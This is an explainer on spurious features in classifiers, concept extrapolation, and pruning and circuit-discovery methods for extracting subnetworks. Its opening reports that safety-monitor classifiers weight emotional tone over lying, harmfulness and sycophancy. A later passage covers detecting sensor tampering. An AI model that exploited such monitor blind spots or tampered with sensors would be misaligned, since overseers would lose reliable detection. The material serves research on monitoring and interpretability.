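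A single number for each feature, its strength, predicts most of the outcomes. As with chess ratings, the difference between two strengths gives the expected margin of victory. When the researchers left out a pair and calculated the strengths from the rest, the strengths correctly predicted the winner of that pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

The strongest features included the language of a text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy, which a safety monitor most needs to detect, were among the weakest. When lying and emotional tone conflicted, the classifier relied on tone, even for a passage in which every sentence was an absurd lie. Harmfulness became stronger relative to other features in a model with 27 billion parameters.

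For probes, a short calculation explains the strengths. Let **a** be the change in the average activations when feature A goes from absent to present, and let **b** be the same for B. A simple probe trained on texts where A and B go together points in the direction **a** + **b**. A text with only A differs from a text with only B by **a** − **b**. The difference between their scores is therefore

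(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|²

because the two **a** · **b** terms cancel. The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. This works less well for fine-tuning, where some features that barely move the average activations, such as a single planted string, are much stronger than the formula suggests.

AI agents carried out most of these experiments. The person who directed them thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

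### Adding examples that conflict

The most direct remedy is to label some photographs in which the features conflict. A camel on grass with the label 1 rules out "sand" and "camel and sand". A cow on sand with the label 0 rules out "camel or sand", leaving only "camel". Two photographs would be enough for a person choosing among these four rules, but networks usually need more.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes a reason why a small number of conflicting examples can work. Under the usual training objective, an example affects the weights in proportion to how far the network's probability for the correct label is from 1. Suppose 950 photographs match and 50 conflict. Once the network has learned the sand rule, it might give the correct label a probability of 0.999 for each matching photograph and 0.001 for each conflicting one. The matching photographs then have a combined effect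 on the weights of 950 × 0.001 = 0.95, compared with almost 50 for the conflicting ones. This difference can be enough for a capable network to learn the harder feature, but the results varied from run to run, and some networks never learned it. A network can also memorise the exceptions instead.

In the Qwen3 experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share of the training data. The researchers tried adding one of the two missing combinations in full, such as English code labelled as code. The classifier then handled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of pairs. It failed systematically when the unwanted feature was much stronger, and most of the failures involved features such as lying. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped with fine-tuning but had almost no effect on probes.

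This assumes that someone knows which features conflict. For language models, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) suggests training a small model briefly to see which examples it learns early. The remaining examples are more likely to depend on harder features, so the main model trains on them more often.

### Training two classifiers to disagree

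Sometimes the two features always agree in the labelled data but disagree in some of the unlabelled data. Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI calls the general problem "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. A system would learn a separate classifier for each feature and ask a person which one they meant.

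Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* turned this into a test in 2022. Its HappyFaces images show faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them. In the labelled set, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD". The unlabelled set contains all four combinations, and the mix rate is the share of its images in which face and word conflict. An algorithm has to use both sets to produce one classifier for expressions and one for words.

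If both classifiers read the word, one is always right and the other is right half the time. Their average is then 75%, so only a higher score shows progress. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged about 90% across mix rates from 0 to 30%.

One reader of the benchmark pointed out that the task resembles clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, two of which would match the labelled images. One of the remaining groups can be put with "happy" and the other with "sad" in two ways, each giving one of the two classifiers.

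But sorting the images into four groups assumes that there are two features. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong calls the number of features a human judgement. His example is a set of images with either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in either digit would work as a feature too. The unlabelled data determine which features a method can separate. Many images of a 0 above a 1 let it separate the top digit from the bottom one, while images that mix the left and right halves of digits let it separate other features.

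Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, trained two output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network. Both heads learn to give the correct label on labelled images. On each batch of unlabelled images, ACE does the following:

1. For every image, it multiplies the probability that head 1 answers 0 by the probability that head 2 answers 1. It also does this with the answers reversed.
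2. It selects the k images with the highest product for each kind of disagreement.
3. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those images, and leaves the other unlabelled images alone.

Writing p1(0) for the probability that head 1 answers 0, and y for the correct label, training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the average of −log p1(y) − log p2(y) over the labelled images
- λ times the average of −log p1(0) − log p2(1) over the k images selected for "0 and 1"
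- λ times the average of −log p1(1) − log p2(0) over the k images selected for "1 and 0"

The number λ sets how much disagreement counts. Here is an example with four unlabelled photographs and k = 1, where an answer of 1 means the "camel on sand" class:

| Photograph | p1(1) | p2(1) | Head 1 says 0, head 2 says 1 | Head 1 says 1, head 2 says 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
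| Camel on sand | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cow on sand | 0.60 | 0.70 | **0.28** | 0.18 |
| Camel on grass | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.19 | **0.29** |

ACE selects the two photographs in which the features conflict. It pushes head 1's output towards 0 for the cow on sand and towards 1 for the camel on grass, so head 1 becomes an animal detector. It pushes head 2's output the other way, so head 2 becomes a ground detector. Small initial differences between the heads determine which head learns which feature.

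The value of k depends on an assumed minimum mix rate, and ACE's objective is sound as long as the true rate is at least that high. Two earlier methods need more specific conditions. DivDis makes the heads' answers statistically independent, which typically suits a mix rate of 50%. D-BAT makes the heads disagree on every unlabelled image. Across six datasets, ACE with an assumed minimum of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that.

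Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds set, with labels for the birds but none for the backgrounds:

| Method | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, assumed minimum 50% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

ACE learned to detect the background quite well without any background labels. Its worst-group accuracy for birds is well below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with a balanced labelled set. The training set-ups differ, but labelled examples where bird and background conflict are probably worth using when they are available.

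ACE also did fairly well at detecting sensor tampering, the problem that led ARC to study different mechanisms behind the same output. On one of two datasets, it came within a percentage point of the best method, which learns from cases where the sensors contradict each other. On the other dataset, it beat the simple baselines but not the best method. ACE doesn't use contradictions between sensors, so it might be useful against tampering that doesn't produce any.

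The two heads may also learn to disagree about some irrelevant feature, and a person still has to choose between them. Even if the person chooses well, only the output is specific to one feature, because both heads share the network below them, which has to represent both features. Methods that assign each feature to its own part of a network avoid this.

### When one feature is built from others

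In all these cases, someone with perfect labels and balanced data could train a network on A and ignore B. But training on A alone can also fail because A is too hard to learn without B. Michaud and colleagues showed this with a task they call compositional multitask sparse parity.

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input in the task consists of control bits followed by task bits. Every control bit has its own fixed set of task bits, and these sets don't overlap. The correct output is the parity of all the task bits whose control bit is on. In this small version, the first control bit selects task bits 1 and 2, and the second selects task bits 3 and 4:

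| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1011 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1011 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1011 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are atomic samples, each with one control bit on. The third is a composite sample, and its output is the XOR of the other two outputs. The network receives only the bits and the correct output, so it has to learn which task bits determine the output.

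The main experiment used 4 control bits and 64 task bits, with 4 task bits for each control bit. In the composite task, all four control bits were on, and the answer was the parity of 16 of the 64 task bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion samples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of the composite task and the four atomic tasks, so only a fifth of the samples were composite. Of these networks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, most of them within 200 million.

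Parity is hard to learn because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than chance. The missing bit reverses the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that already computes the four atomic parities only has to combine those four values.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the atomic parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn much faster than networks with one, though 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also succeeded. Even these learned faster than networks trained only on the composite task, so the atomic tasks must help in some way that doesn't depend on a second layer.

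A network for the composite task alone exists, since one can be made by permanently switching on all four control bits in any of the 27 successful networks. Training on that task alone didn't find one in the time allowed. Getting a narrow network for a task like this may require training a broad one first and then cutting it down, which Michaud and colleagues went on to try by pruning. However, they call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a large body of text before they can learn to drive.

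## How is a subnetwork cut out of a trained network?

When a trained network already exists, an experimenter can try to cut the wanted detector out of it instead of training a new one. Most methods share five steps. To get a dog detector out of a dog-and-cat network, the experimenter would:

1. Collect photographs with and without dogs, and choose a measure of how well the network tells them apart.
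2. Choose which kind of part to remove: single weights, whole neurons, or connections between larger blocks.
3. Find out which parts dog detection needs.
4. Remove the others.
5. Decide whether to train what remains.

As in training, the photographs have to separate dogs from whatever usually appears with them. Removing single weights allows a finer cut than removing whole neurons. In the AND/XOR network, removing neurons leaves AND with four weights, while removing single weights leaves it with three. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, chose single weights because two functions can share a neuron without sharing the weights that lead into it.

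The methods differ mainly in the third step. Some score each part, some train a mask, and some search through the connections.

### Scoring the parts

The most direct test is to remove a part and see how much worse the network gets. Michaud and colleagues define the ablation score of a part g as

s(g) = |L(without g) − L(full network)|

where L is the average loss, or error, on data for the wanted feature. They remove the parts with the lowest scores first and continue until the network is small enough.

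In the AND/XOR network, let the loss be the mean squared error over the four inputs, and set removed neurons to zero. The full network makes no errors, so each neuron's score is the loss after removing it. For AND, h1 scores 0 and h2 scores 0.25, because without h2 the output is wrong by 1 on one of the four inputs. For XOR, removing h1 gives errors of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so h1 scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5, and h2 scores 1. Someone extracting AND would therefore remove h1, and someone extracting XOR would keep both neurons.

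Each score takes a separate run through the data, which is impractical when there are a billion weights to test. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when a weight changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every weight. Multiplying each weight's gradient by the change that would bring the weight to zero, and adding up the results for all the weights θᵢ in g, gives the attribution score:

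ŝ(g) = |Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ) · (−θᵢ)|

This assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight goes from its current value to zero. In the AND/XOR network, the estimate is 0 for both neurons and both features. The network is perfect, so its loss is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero even though large changes would increase the loss a lot. Real networks are rarely perfect, so the problem is usually less severe. When Michaud and colleagues pruned the language model Llama-3.2-1B for Python code, the attribution scores correlated moderately with the true ablation scores.

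Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, avoid the flat minimum by using the gradient of the feature detector's output instead of the loss. One of their scores multiplies a part's activation by this gradient and averages the absolute value over the inputs. In the AND/XOR network, h1 scores 0 and h2 scores 0.25 for the AND output, and they score 1 and 0.5 for the XOR output. Hamblin and colleagues used this approach to extract subnetworks for individual detectors in image networks, with 2,000 photographs as inputs and the surviving weights left unchanged. These subnetworks preserved the detectors' responses better than subnetworks of the same size made by keeping the largest weights, which can matter a great deal to the whole network but very little to one feature.

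Another remedy is to add the next term of the approximation, which accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the AND/XOR network, this gives exactly the right scores, because the loss is a quadratic function of each neuron's activation. For language models, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in gradient estimates comes from the layers after the part being scored. Corrections that accounted only for the part itself made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. Their correction takes about three times as long as a backward pass, so they first score every part with the uncorrected gradient estimate and then correct only the scores that look unreliable. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

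Even exact scores for individual parts don't predict the effect of removing several at once. If a network has two copies of a detector, each can score 0 because the other still works, so the experimenter removes both and the network loses the detector altogether. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that the usual methods estimate the effect of changing each connection separately, and proposes estimating the effect of changing several together.

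### What to put in place of a removed part

The choice of replacement value affects the scores. Here they are for the AND/XOR network:

| Replacement value | AND: h1 | AND: h2 | XOR: h1 | XOR: h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| The neuron's average | 0 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Its value on a random input | 0 | 0.38 | 1 | 1.5 |

With zero, h1 looks more important for XOR than h2. With either of the other choices, h2 looks more important.

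Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain such differences by distinguishing deletion, the loss of information that the part carried, from spoofing, in which the replacement value carries false information. Setting h1 to zero does both. On the input 01, both hidden neurons are then 0, so the XOR output is the same as for the input 00. On the input 11, h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, a combination that never occurs in the intact network, and the output drops to −2.

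To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson train a constant to replace a part with the lowest possible loss. In the AND/XOR network, this constant is the average. They compared it with other replacements in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median part, the best constant raised the loss 11% as much as zero did, 33% as much as the average did, and 18% as much as a value from a random input did. Most of the apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore due to spoofing.

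Another option, counterfactual ablation, replaces the part's value with its value on a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that constructing these pairs is feasible for sentences built from a template but much harder for natural text or tasks with several steps.

Counterfactual ablation also removes very little. The ablated parts still supply almost everything that the original and counterfactual sentences have in common. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) compared the original values passing along GPT-2 Small's connections with the replacement values. On the names task, their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. It was 0.597 when the replacement values came from an unrelated sentence.

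Yu and colleagues therefore prefer zero ablation as the stricter choice. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer matched inputs, citing the argument that zeros and averages push a network too far from the activations that actually occur. Counterfactual ablation, which uses these matched inputs, is useful for finding out how the full network tells one name from another. But the resulting subnetwork can't run alone, because it needs the full network to process the matched input. Zero ablation is the relevant test for a dog detector that has to work by itself, because the removed weights will be gone.

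According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a model cut down by zero ablation has to keep more of its parts to perform well. Some parts may contribute nothing specific to the task, only a roughly constant value that later layers depend on. Replacing a part's output with its average is a good compromise. The average is a constant, so an experimenter can add it to the biases of the next layer and discard the part.

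### Training a mask

An experimenter can also train the mask directly, which takes account of how the parts work together. Csordás and colleagues freeze the network's weights and give each weight its own trainable number l. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)). Each l starts at about 2.2, which gives a 90% chance. Training then repeats four steps:

1. For each weight, draw two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1, and compute s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ).
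2. Keep the weight if s is above 0.5, and remove it otherwise.
3. Run the masked network on data for the wanted feature and compute the loss.
4. Adjust every l to reduce the loss plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the l's.

The value s is a Gumbel-sigmoid sample, and the temperature τ controls how close s usually is to 0 or 1. With l = 2.2 and τ = 1, random draws of 0.3 and 0.6 give s = 0.79, so the weight is kept. Draws of 0.01 and 0.9 give s = 0.17, so the weight is removed. Because s is random, training tries many masks. Csordás and colleagues usually sample four to eight per batch.

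The second step causes a difficulty. A small change in l usually doesn't change the decision to keep or remove a weight, so the gradient is zero and gives no information about how to adjust l. The straight-through estimator gets around this by running the network with the yes-or-no decision but calculating the gradient as if the network had used s. As a formula, the mask value is

b = [1(s > 0.5) − s] + s

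where 1(s > 0.5) is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant. When training ends, the experimenter keeps every weight with a probability above 0.5 and removes the others.

Csordás and colleagues restrict each mask value to 0 or 1, because a value in between would rescale the weight and could change what the network computes. In the AND/XOR network, for example, a mask value of 0.5 on the weight from h2 to the XOR output would turn h1 − 2·h2 into h1 − h2, which is OR. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the network contains an OR detector.

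The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose each kept weight in the AND/XOR network adds a fixed penalty to the loss. The three-weight AND detector makes no errors, so its loss comes only from the penalty, while an empty network has a loss of 0.25. If the penalty is 0.05 per weight, the detector's loss is 0.15 and it is worth keeping. If the penalty is 0.1, the detector's loss is 0.3, and the best mask removes every weight.

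#### The completeness term

If a network has two copies of a detector, the penalty favours keeping only one, so the discarded part of the network can still detect the feature. This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove that ability or find everything the network uses for it.

Yu and colleagues therefore add a completeness term in their method DiscoGP. It reverses the mask, so that every kept part goes and every removed part stays, and penalises the leftover network unless it is reduced to guessing. For an input with K possible answers, the term is

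−(1/K) · Σ log p(k)

where p(k) is the probability that the leftover network gives to answer k, and the sum runs over all K answers. With two answers, the term is lowest when both have a probability of 0.5, which gives 0.69. If the leftover network is 99% sure of one answer, the term is 2.31. With two copies of AND, the only way to bring it down is to include both copies in the mask.

The full objective is a weighted sum of the completeness term, a size penalty and a term that rewards the masked network for giving the same answers as the original. The completeness term doesn't ensure that the kept parts serve only A. If every function of the network passes through one layer, moving a few essential weights from that layer into the subnetwork would make the leftover network fail at everything, including A.

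#### What masks can create

Mask training searches a vast number of possible subnetworks, and some may perform well by accident. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) used DiscoGP on networks that process speech. One task was to identify which of 15 vowels a speaker had pronounced. A subnetwork of the trained speech model HuBERT was right 89.2% of the time, but masking a network with random weights still gave 77.3%. The trained weights helped, but masking can evidently create much of the ability by itself.

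### Searching through the connections

Most work of this kind on language models removes connections between blocks instead of single weights. A transformer consists of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which are small layered networks that process each word separately. Each block's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier blocks. An experimenter can therefore cut the connection from one block to a later one by subtracting the first block's output from the later block's input. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a set of connections that performs a task. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections between blocks.

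#### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated a search that researchers had previously done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output:

1. Take one connection into the current block and replace its value with its value on a matched input.
2. Measure how far the circuit's predictions are from the full network's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.
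3. If the divergence has grown by less than a threshold, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. After testing every connection into the block, move on to an earlier block.

ACDC can handle two copies of a detector better than scoring each part once, because it measures again after each removal. It removes the first copy it tests, since the other still works, and then has to keep the second. Which copy survives therefore depends on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the results in one of their experiments. ACDC was also very sensitive to the replacement values. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it did poorly when the replacement values came from other inputs but found the exact circuits when they were zeros.

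ACDC's main drawback is that it is slow, because it needs a separate run for every connection. The language model CodeLlama-13B has 3.9 million connections, according to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024).

#### Attribution patching

Replacing a value with the value from another input is called activation patching, and attribution patching estimates its effect from the gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to connections. The score of a connection is

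|(value on matched input − value on original input) · gradient|

where the gradient is that of some measure of performance with respect to the connection's value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for every connection, and the experimenter keeps the connections with the highest scores.

The KL divergence can't be the measure because it is at its minimum of 0 before anything changes, so its slope there is zero, as in the AND/XOR network. Syed and colleagues instead used measures such as the difference between the scores for the right and wrong answers. But on the one task where they checked, the estimates matched the true effects only weakly, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect linear fit).

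*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a common refinement, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient at several points between the matched input and the original one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) recommends five points, which makes the method five times slower. The resulting circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour well, although the scores didn't match the true patching effects closely, so a method can apparently choose good circuits without measuring each connection accurately. *RelP* (2025) takes as much compute as ordinary attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a different signal, which spreads the output's value back through the layers according to set rules. Its scores came closer to the true effects.

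#### Edge pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues trained a mask over the connections instead. For a mask value z between 0 and 1, the later block receives

z · (original value) + (1 − z) · (value on matched input)

Training moves the z's towards 0 or 1 while keeping the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, and a threshold at the end settles any that remain in between. Here an intermediate value blends two inputs and doesn't rescale a weight. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on the names task in GPT-2 Small, with circuits that kept about 3.4% of the connections:

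| Method | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | not run | 0.92 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours | 3.47 | 3.78 |
| Edge pruning | 46 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Choosing randomly between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so only edge pruning beat guessing by this measure. Syed and colleagues had judged attribution patching more favourably because they measured how well each method recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand. Attribution patching did better than ACDC on two of their three tasks. But hand-found circuits are imperfect, as they acknowledge, and a circuit that resembles one may still give the wrong answers.

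Edge pruning takes a lot of memory. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 high-end GPUs to apply it to CodeLlama-13B. The circuit they found for evaluating logical expressions had 1,041 connections and was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model.

A circuit found by ACDC or edge pruning can have 3% of a network's connections but contain much more than 3% of its weights, because these methods leave the weights inside each remaining block untouched. DiscoGP can mask both connections and weights. On the names task, it kept 2% of GPT-2 Small's connections and 1.8% of the weights it could remove.

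### Training before or after the cut

With recovery training, an experimenter can prune much more heavily and then repair the damage. An experimenter can also train the network before pruning so that fewer neurons matter. Michaud and colleagues did this with a penalty called the group lasso, which takes the square root of the sum of each neuron's squared weights and adds up the results. Two weights of 3 and 4 add √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty if they belong to the same neuron and 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different ones. Training with this penalty on the wanted task therefore tends to concentrate the weights in fewer neurons.

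After either kind of training, a subnetwork's success no longer shows that the original network contained the detector. For example, Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B for Python code and then trained it further. After a moderate amount of this training, removing random parts had worked about as well as removing the parts with the lowest attribution scores.

Distillation uses none of the old weights. A small new network, the student, learns to imitate the output probabilities of the old one, the teacher. These probabilities contain more information than labels do. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70% chance of being a dog and 25% of being a wolf, the student can learn something about how the two look alike. To bring out such details, experimenters often divide the teacher's raw scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities. For two answers with raw scores of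 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 88% and 12% at T = 2.

A student network trained by distillation isn't limited to what a mask can produce. It could learn the five-weight XOR network, for example. But distillation trains a new network instead of extracting part of the teacher. A successful student therefore shows that a small dog detector exists and that training can find it with the teacher's help, but not whether the teacher contained one.

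Michaud and colleagues compared the approaches on handwritten digits, where the narrow task was to recognise even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning with further training needed fewer examples than distillation for a network of the same size. It also produced smaller networks, since the other methods couldn't reliably reach the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. For Python code, pruning Llama-3.2-1B needed much less data than training a student from scratch to imitate the larger Llama-3.1-8B. This helps anyone who already has a suitable model, but the pruned network had a head start because its weights came from earlier training. Michaud and colleagues didn't test what their pruned language models could still do outside Python, so these models may have kept abilities unrelated to it.

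### Choosing a method

The broadest comparison of methods for finding circuits is by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks and five models. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measured how much of the full model's performance each circuit recovered. The score is the average gap between this share and 100%, so 0 is best. These are some of the results, with the small language model Qwen-2.5 0.5B in the last two columns:

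| Method | Names task, GPT-2 Small | Names task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, perhaps because it is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, so its scores may not predict the effect of removing many at once. On the larger models, exact patching took too long and the trained mask needed too much memory. Methods that scored whole blocks did poorly, because keeping a block means keeping all its connections.

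Other comparisons favour trained masks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) concludes that they tend to outperform step-by-step searches and scoring methods, and ranks DiscoGP best. When Yu and colleagues set the removed connections to zero, the ACDC circuit for the names task was right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing between two names, while DiscoGP's circuit was right every time.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit with counterfactual ablation, and circuits found with the same ablation did best. Yu and colleagues tested with zero ablation, which DiscoGP had trained with but ACDC had not used. A circuit works best under the conditions used to select it, so an experimenter should search with the ablation that matches the intended use.

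For a detector that has to run alone, a good choice is a trained mask with zero ablation, or with mean ablation if changing the biases is acceptable. EAP-IG is a good start for finding which connections in a large language model matter for a task, and a slower method can then check the connections it selects. Syed and colleagues improved their results this way, by running ACDC on the connections that attribution patching had kept. Someone who only needs a small, capable model should prune and then train, or distil if no suitable model is available to prune.

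To remove a feature, an experimenter needs something like the completeness term to find spare copies of it, plus a separate check that the other features still work. Removal can fail even when the search is perfect, because two features may depend on the same weights, as AND and XOR do. Methods that split each weight into a sum of components are designed to avoid this problem.

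## How can an extracted subnetwork be tested?

A mask can leave a working dog detector even if the original network never used one. A network with N weights has 2^N possible masks, and a search through that many can create a new detector, just as deleting one weight turned the XOR detector into a detector for "x1 but not x2". Researchers have found accurate subnetworks even in untrained networks.

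### Accurate subnetworks in untrained networks

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave image networks random weights and never changed those weights. They trained a score for each weight and kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer. A subnetwork with 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a Wide ResNet-50 classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights did equally well. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

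Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by counting the possible masks. Let q be the chance that a given mask leaves a good enough network, and S the number of masks. If the masks were independent, the chance that none worked would be (1 − q)^S. Suppose q is one in a billion. With 30 weights there are about a billion masks, and the chance that none works is 34%. With 34 weights there are about 17 billion masks, and that chance falls to about 1 in 30 million. Real masks overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but the experiments fit it. The subnetworks were most accurate when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. Choosing the same number of weights from a wider network also raised accuracy.

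*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved that a large enough random network almost certainly contains a close copy of any given ReLU network with bounded weights. For example, a mask can copy a weight of 0.5 by keeping two paths through a random hidden layer, each with one weight before the ReLU and one after it. If the first path has weights 0.7 and 0.71, it outputs 0.497·x for a positive input x and 0 for a negative one. If the second has weights −0.6 and −0.84, it outputs 0 for a positive input and 0.504·x for a negative one. Together, the two paths multiply any input by about 0.5. A wide enough layer almost certainly has such a pair for every weight in the target network, and the mask removes everything else. The random network must be twice as deep as the one it copies and much wider, though later proofs need far less extra width.

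Removing whole neurons is less powerful than removing individual weights. Malach and colleagues showed that, in networks with one hidden layer, it can do no more than training the output weights on top of random neurons, a method that can't efficiently imitate even a single ReLU neuron. A detector found by removing neurons is therefore less likely to have been created by the removal than one found by removing weights.

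Proving that these subnetworks exist doesn't make them easy to find, but search methods have improved. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) tested the method of Ramanujan and colleagues on small pictures of clothing. The subnetworks it found were between 18.6% and 84.4% accurate, depending on the share of weights kept in each layer. Their own method adds a dummy score for each real one and, in its basic form, keeps the top half of all the scores, so training determines how many real weights remain. A version that keeps a smaller share, set in advance, removed 81% of the random weights and produced a subnetwork that was 82.7% accurate, using about as much computation as ordinary training. In *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) removed 90.5% of the weights of an untrained Wide ResNet-50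 and reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They also reached 80% by removing half the weights of an untrained vision transformer, which reaches 87% after training.

High accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that training created a detector in the network. In the vowel experiment with HuBERT, masking random weights gave most of the accuracy that masking the trained weights did.

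### From one working mask to a double dissociation

Suppose a network reports separately whether a photograph contains a dog and whether it contains a cat, and guessing is right half the time. If each detector were a separate module, the tests would give results something like these invented ones:

| Network | Accuracy on dogs | Accuracy on cats |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 95% | 95% |
| Dog subnetwork alone | 94% | 50% |
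| Full network without the dog subnetwork | 52% | 93% |
| Cat subnetwork alone | 50% | 94% |
| Full network without the cat subnetwork | 94% | 53% |

The dog subnetwork's 94% score shows that a small dog detector exists, if the test photographs were not used in the search for it. A stricter version of the test, called adversarial ablation, looks for the way of ablating the removed parts that harms the subnetwork's performance most. Neither version shows that the full network used this detector.

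The 50% on cats shows that the subnetwork doesn't report cats. It may still represent them, and the experimenter would need probes to find out. Masks can also produce this kind of selectivity by themselves. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) found this in a control experiment in *Break It Down*. Their image networks had to pick the odd one out of four pictures. Three pictures followed a rule that combined two features, such as "one shape is inside the other" and "the shapes touch", and the fourth broke it. The researchers trained a separate mask for each feature, then repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. They found subnetworks that detected one feature and not the other in the random networks too. In six comparisons between trained and untrained ResNet-50 image networks, the subnetworks' results never differed significantly.

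Removing the subnetwork was more informative. In the untrained ResNet-50s, accuracy fell to chance for both features. In an untrained BERT-Small, a small language model, the remaining network often did better on the feature whose subnetwork had been removed, whereas removing a module should have the opposite effect. Removal distinguished trained from untrained networks in three of the six ResNet-50 comparisons and in all four for BERT-Small. However, Lepori and colleagues chose the mask-training settings that gave the clearest separation in the trained networks, then reused them on the untrained ones. The untrained networks might have done better with settings chosen for them.

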